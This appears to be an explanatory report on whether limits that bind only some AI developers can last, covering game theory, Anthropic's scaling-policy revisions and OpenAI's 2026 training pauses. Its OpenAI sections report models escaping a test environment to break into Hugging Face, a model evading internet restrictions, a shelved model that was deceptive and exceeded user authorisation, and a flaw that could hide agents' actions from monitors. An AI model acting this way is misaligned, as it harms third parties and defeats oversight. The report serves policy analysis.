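# Whether limits that bind only some AI developers can last

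## What it means for a limit to bind only some developers

Partial restraint is a limit that binds some competitors in a market or race but not others. In AI, the competitors are the companies that build the most capable models, and the limit usually takes one of two forms. A compute limit caps the chips or computation a developer may obtain, or may use for a given purpose. A capability limit forbids a developer to build, use or release a model above a stated level of ability, sometimes only until the developer meets a condition such as passing an outside safety test. Either can be part of a policy of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development.

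Limiting every AI developer in the world would require an authority over all of them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in an essay on restraining AI capabilities that no such authority exists. Limits therefore tend to bind only some developers. Those developers bear the burden while the rest go on training and selling, and the worry is that the limit will not last because the bound developers will fall behind, lobby for relief or quietly break it. Wage controls, oil quotas and bans on aerosol sprays raised the same worry decades ago.

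### The competitors and what they build

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models in December 2026. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States. The main foreign rivals are Chinese firms such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026).

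In ordinary use, a frontier developer is any company building models at or near the best existing level. Most laws instead use training compute, which is easier to measure. It is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares measuring compute to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus.

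Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which is another, much shorter round of training on new material. Nobody can recall the copies, so a limit imposed after the release does little to restrict that model.

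Distillation can pass on much of a model's ability without any published weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) that the smaller model reproduces much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

Open weights and distillation are channels of diffusion, the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's ideas, published methods, model outputs or stolen models. Diffusion makes it hard to estimate catch-up time, the time an unbound follower needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped. A follower that relies on the leader's outputs may close most of the gap quickly and then slow down because it has little left to copy.

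### Four ways to end up with a partial limit

The simplest such limit is one company's public promise not to train or release models beyond some point, while its rivals promise nothing. Carlsmith separates two versions. A company with a head start can "burn" its lead by pausing to work on safety and resuming before the others catch up, so the pause can last no longer than the lead. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. The companies still racing then go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid, though it can put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

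An agreement that only some developers sign has much the same weakness. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary set of safety practices, in May 2024. It also lists five companies that had agreed by June 2026 to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer. These agreements cover safety practices and testing and do not cap training, but a training cap with the same signatories would not bind the companies that have not signed.

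A law can also be partial, either because it exempts developers below a certain size or because its reach stops at a border. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both use size. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though Maldonado notes that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer under the Californian law, but the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Department of Technology has until 1 January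 2027 to advise on updating California's thresholds, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The European Commission can change its own threshold without a new law, but had not committed to doing so as of April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it requires all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. The EU's extra duties also concern the management of large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says its AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Neither law caps training. California may go further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports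 that in November a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns of dangerous systems and allowing government limits on the use of AI to design AI. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If they kept the present thresholds, the new limits would bind only developers that meet the existing definitions.

Those definitions can cover too few developers or too many. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but they conceded in the same list of findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Distillation is an obvious way for that to happen, because the smaller model can have the ability without the training compute. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado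 reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that provision and aligned the law with California's wording. Fine-tuning also makes it unclear which developers are covered. An article in Lawfare observes that if the compute behind an open-weight model counts towards the fine-tuner's total, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service. If it does not count, firms such as Cursor and Harvey, which sell coding and legal tools, could offer near-frontier models with little oversight.

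Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models than its drafters had in mind. The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

Gaps at borders are harder to close than gaps at thresholds, because a legislature can rewrite a definition but cannot legislate for another country. The EU's AI Act does cover foreign companies that offer models on the EU market, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that it may cover even models a company never releases publicly. A developer with no business in Europe is much less exposed to it. Carlsmith is considerably more optimistic about a government restraining companies within its own country than about restraint between countries.

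The last way is to impose a limit on a rival. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, are meant to limit the compute of Chinese developers, who never agreed to this. The party that sets such a limit is not bound by it, and the rival has strong reason to look for a way around it.

### A worked example with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3, in arbitrary units that cover everything the developer cares about, including safety. If both race, each gets 1. A developer that restrains itself while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing alone is not yet specified, and two different values for it produce quite different situations.

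| A developer's payoff | Other restrains | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 2 in the first version, 4 in the second | 1 |

In the first version, racing alone has a payoff of 2. Suppose *p* is one developer's estimate of the probability that the other will restrain itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above one half.

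Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters. Together they can bring down a stag, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Neither developer here wants to cheat a partner who is keeping to the limit, because keeping to it as well yields 3 rather than 2. But doubt about the other can stop either developer from restraining itself. The remedy is assurance, meaning grounds for a bound party to believe that its rivals are also bound and are complying. An inspector might provide it, as might an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. If that raises a developer's confidence from 40% to 60%, its best choice changes without any payment being made.

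Now let racing alone pay 4. The expected payoff from racing becomes 4*p* + (1− *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is exactly 1 more than the 3*p* from restraining, whatever the value of *p*. Even a developer who is certain that the other will restrain does better by racing. Both race, both get 1, and both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone does nothing for it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, with a payment for restraining or a penalty for racing worth more than 1. A payment of this sort is a quid pro quo, the term for whatever a bound party asks for or receives in return for accepting the limit. (A penalty still depends on inspection, since somebody has to catch the offender.)

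In cases between these two versions, the remedies can partly substitute for each other. If racing alone pays 2.5, a developer needs more than two-thirds confidence in its rival's restraint to have reason to restrain itself. If racing alone pays 3, the two choices are equally good even for a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint. In the first version, paying a developer half a unit to restrain lowers the required confidence from 50% to 25%. A release clause, which frees a bound developer from the limit if a rival exceeds it, can raise the 0 in the table. If the developer can resume in time to end up with 0.5, the required confidence in the first version falls to one third. In the second version, the clause gives the developer no reason to restrain, because racing alone pays 4 and mutual restraint pays 3. It may still discourage the rival from cheating by shortening the head start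 it would gain.

People disagree about which version describes AI. Axios calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, and reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a July 2026 petition for pacing say no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." But that complaint is consistent with both versions, since a lab that restrains itself alone gets 0 in each. Telling them apart requires knowing whether a lab would still race if it were sure the others had stopped.

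Carlsmith thinks limits that bind only some AI developers may well not last, and illustrates this with two countries racing to build superintelligence. In the example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it alone, 60% if the other gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing ahead of a rival who is holding back thus adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If extinction is worth 0, a surviving world led by your own country is worth 1, and the world after mutual restraint is worth halfway between that and a world led by the rival, then restraint beats rushing ahead of a restrained rival as long as you value the rival-led world at more than about one ninth. Someone who thinks a rival's victory is hardly better than extinction will rush anyway, so the disagreement over whether to rush is partly about how bad it would be to lose. Carlsmith also considers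 a player who does not believe in the danger at all, and who would race whatever the others did and refuse a mutual slowdown even if offered one. That makes the situation worse than in either case above.

### Three questions for every case

How fast unbound developers advance affects both what they gain by racing while others hold back and what bound developers lose by holding back. A bound leader whose rivals need a long time to catch up can withstand a limit that would ruin a company only a few weeks ahead.

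In the example, *p* is the probability that a developer's rivals are also bound. Uncertainty about *p* matters most among the developers a limit covers, because a competitor openly outside the limit is known to be unbound. For that competitor *p* is zero, so restraining yields 0 and racing yields 1 in both versions of the game. The assurance game then gives a developer no more reason to restrain itself than the prisoner's dilemma does, until somebody brings the outsider under the limit or makes up the difference in payoff.

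Those bound by a limit may ask for money or something else in return. A trade union that accepts a cap on wages may want a cap on prices. A company may want a release clause, or a government's promise to go after competitors that the limit doesn't yet bind.

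## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was made conditional

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind, whether or not its rivals did the same. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and any duty to delay now depends on what other developers are doing.

### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions that a model with those abilities needs. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2, and gave as an example of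 that level a model that provides information about biological weapons too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it can copy itself.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail. If the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

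Anthropic built in a margin because a model can cross a threshold between two tests. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. It designed the tests to trigger when a model was still a sixfold increase below the level of real concern. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, its effective compute could therefore increase fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

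In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that a dangerous model is acceptable because other companies' models are dangerous too. It could loosen these commitments in response to others' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments first. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

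The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could therefore trigger the exception. Yet the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and doesn't mention competitors in that sentence.

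### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 on 24 February, reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It was more worried about the higher levels. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has its own scale of security levels for model weights, and considers the fifth, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic concluded that it might be unable to meet its own higher standards without help from governments and other companies.

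Anthropic also found it much harder than expected to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic took precautions anyway. One purpose of the thresholds had been to persuade rivals and governments to do the same, but evidence this ambiguous was not going to persuade them. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

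Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly argues that this is a collective action problem, because catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them pauses to make its models safer and the others carry on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but it changed the policy because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

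In the two-developer example, a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0. Anthropic's argument adds that the rest of the world may lose as well. This requires rivals to be close enough to take the lead during the pause and less careful than the company that stopped. Both conditions could be true, but any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The claim about safety research is also open to dispute because, as Carlsmith noted, a company that drops out can put more of its resources into that work.

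Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The more demanding measures, including security at roughly RAND's fourth level, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

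### What Appendix A requires

The commitments that depend on competitors are in Appendix A. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then commits to |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
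| "Strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

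The first commitment is what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Under the second, Anthropic will hold back if it is confident that the others are doing so, which is how a sensible player behaves in an assurance game. The third is designed so that Anthropic gives up little by keeping it.

The first two commitments leave a large gap. Suppose two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only one can show that its model is safe. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and one of its competitors is not careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. The collective-action argument is about this same situation, so the gap is presumably deliberate.

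Anthropic decides whether a commitment applies. It does not define "clear", "strong", "soon" or "significant lead", and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies and will have to use its best judgement. But if it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Outside reviewers may see an unredacted report and criticise the reasoning in public, but they cannot order a delay.

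In April Anthropic revised the policy to add that it may pause even in cases the appendix does not cover. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks people had misread the earlier policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes in a personal capacity that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

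The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and everything depends on trusting the company.

Karnofsky's account fits the policy from October 2024 onwards better than the original. The 2023 emergency exception was for something close to a rogue state, and the footnote expressly ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in early 2024 because of the promise had good reason to think ordinary competition would not undo it. By 2025 the policy contained the release clause, although little in the summary suggested it.

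Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had left the promise in place and used the release clause instead of pausing, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

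Williams and Freund still see a drawback in making the promise conditional. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report that admits risks are unacceptably high while justifying a release won't have that effect. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing more in return. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation than Anthropic did.

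Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if rivals did not keep up, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Similar clauses elsewhere

OpenAI's clause works like Anthropic's old one. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards against a dangerous capability if another developer produces a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. DeepMind recommends some safeguards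 for the whole industry, because they do much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do. The framework includes no test for whether those developers have done enough.

The difference matters most when a developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it needs evidence that a rival is careless before it can loosen them. Anthropic can go ahead in the same situation, because it has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

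The Second London Naval Treaty of March 1936 included a release clause. The treaty limited new British, American and French battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, so an "escalator" clause would raise the gun limit to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the lower figure by April 1937, and would let a signatory exceed the tonnage limit if a country outside the treaty did. In February 1938, after reports that Japan was building much larger ships, the three governments asked it for an assurance that it was not. They had no proof, but when Japan refused, they treated the refusal as reason enough to invoke the clause, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

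### The threshold finding of November 2026

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for automated AI research, which it also uses to decide whether a model is highly capable. The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company "observes or expects" its AI to make two years' progress in one, compared with the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. If an ordinary year brings the equivalent of nine times as much computation, such a year would bring about 81 times as much.

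On 5 November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which had seen extensive internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

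*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's filings from shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public, which show its position changing quickly. On 2 November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the finding concerns the speed of the company's research and does not depend on any single model.

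Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. The policy called on it to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test Claude's alignment systematically, and improve internal testing for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic also had to report on this work and submit the reports to outside review. The policy still only recommended that the industry take the stronger step of arguing convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

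Appendix A probably added nothing. Its first two commitments apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model, and Anthropic had said that its newest one was not. Even if a future model qualifies, the first commitment would require clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Such evidence would be hard to reconcile with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second would require strong evidence about the safety of every close competitor. Embedded evaluators might eventually supply some of that evidence, but the facts that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. Anthropic has already redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

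Anthropic did delay a model, though, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He writes that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it.

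The threshold finding cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay two weeks earlier, in its first share filing on 26 October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. So eight months after giving up its promise to pause when security fell behind, Anthropic voluntarily did much the same thing. That is some evidence that it will restrain itself without a rule. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, and a six-week delay is little evidence of whether it would accept one that made it lose the lead.

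Outsiders also cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, had promised on 5 November to report within weeks on where the company stood against it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). For now, outsiders' best reason to believe in the delay is that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law. Tech Trenches is scornful of the whole announcement but accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something.

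## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for up to 11 days in September. No rival had promised to pause too, and OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on what rivals did.

Both pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or finding a fact, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software, so a model can do damage during training if the developer does not control which systems it can access.

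### The August pause

In July, OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately restricted inference (running a model to produce outputs) on its research computers. Frontier models there could no longer execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

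On 7 August OpenAI gave a separate reason to slow down. Its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought OpenAI could be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

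OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did not give the dates, but it wrote as though the two weeks were over. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. It continued smaller training runs, evaluations, and the Astra work that already met the new requirements. It did not mention any halt to pretraining. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly calls the pause narrower than the word "pause" implies.

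OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then the company had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

OpenAI gave the break-in, early evidence about Astra and the speed of its internal research as reasons for the slowdown. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. This was a change for Altman, who in 2023 had criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Inc. Russia.

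Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join in. On 14 August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

### The September pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September a different model, still in training, got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

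That wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pretraining could continue, because a model uses no tools at that stage. The restart announcement fits this narrower meaning. The passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in that headline seem to run from 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only the one run, so the wider pause was probably shorter.

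OpenAI decided not to restart training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had searched for others by having teams of AI agents attack its own systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and resumed training without live internet access. It also abandoned the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

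A rival relying on these announcements could not have paused for exactly as long as OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after the fact, and it announced the 1 October restart only on 23 October. A company waiting for that news before resuming its own training would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

Outsiders could not fully confirm the repairs either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and on 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

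### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It did report that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. In this system, automated detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI requires the system for all RL training and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools.

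OpenAI does not monitor everything, so monitoring takes less than 20% of its computing power, but the burden is ongoing. Suppose OpenAI has chips that can do 120 units of work, all of it spent running models. If it monitors that work, 100 units run models and 20 watch them, so the chips do a sixth less of the original work. Over a year, that is a loss of about two months' work, whereas the two pauses together lasted at most 25 days. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI can buy more chips and the pauses stopped some jobs entirely. Even so, the monitoring could be the larger burden, and OpenAI's rivals are free to do without it. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

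Astra itself came out somewhat late. OpenAI said it had needed more time to meet its safety and alignment standards, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how late. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the 7 August announcement, so the decision to slow it down delayed it by less than four weeks.

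On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Cancelling the launch was a commercial sacrifice, but OpenAI gave the model's behaviour as the reason, and there is no sign that the training pauses caused the decision.

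It is hard to show that OpenAI lost any ground to its rivals. It released Astra two weeks after announcing the first pause and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). In December, OpenAI was still one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

None of this is a good measure of how much the lost training time set OpenAI back. Astra was already far enough along in early August for OpenAI to have evidence of its cyber abilities, so two weeks without RL would probably do more harm to later models. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was never released. The models that Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese labs released in August and September are also a poor guide, because much of their training would have happened before OpenAI paused. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 even earlier, around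 the end of July. Inc. Russia reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, said such models could undermine the leading labs' business. OpenAI was under that pressure before it announced any pause.

A setback of two or three weeks may be too small to detect when companies release models at irregular intervals. The evidence rules out a collapse in OpenAI's position but not a modest loss.

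### Would OpenAI have waited longer?

The pauses suggest that a leading lab can stop briefly and keep its lead without any assurance about its rivals. The two-developer example assumes that a developer that restrains itself alone falls behind, but a brief pause may not change the order of the race. If OpenAI had a three-month lead, two weeks would use up about 15% of it, and both pauses together at most 27%. After losing time to one pause in August, OpenAI paused again in September and then gave up a product launch, although Anthropic had publicly said that it saw no need to slow down.

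But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. The models had broken into its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and by late October its review had led it to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its own testing in September had found so many weaknesses that continuing without repairs would have risked another incident, which might have brought legal and political trouble. Altman has also argued that the shift towards safety is worthwhile because it maintains confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI benefits from that confidence because it sells AI.

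These motives change the payoffs. In the example, a developer facing a racing rival gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it holds back. If racing with insecure systems also carries an expected loss of 1.5 from accidents that hurt the developer itself, racing yields −0.5, and stopping is better even if the rival never stops and offers nothing in return. Once the developer has made the repairs, most of the expected loss disappears and racing is better again, which is about when OpenAI restarted.

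OpenAI's self-interest in fixing problems explains most of what happened, but not all of it. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold partly to gather more evidence of alignment, which is a more demanding condition than closing a security hole. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, though that decision had a commercial side too, since customers do not want a model that misreports its work. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from being lazy.

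The ban on live internet access during training is better evidence of lasting restraint. It has no fixed end date, and it presumably makes it harder to train models for research on the web. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was still in place on 18 November, nearly seven weeks after the restart. So OpenAI has kept the ban in place for longer than either of its pauses lasted, with no commitment from its rivals to do the same.

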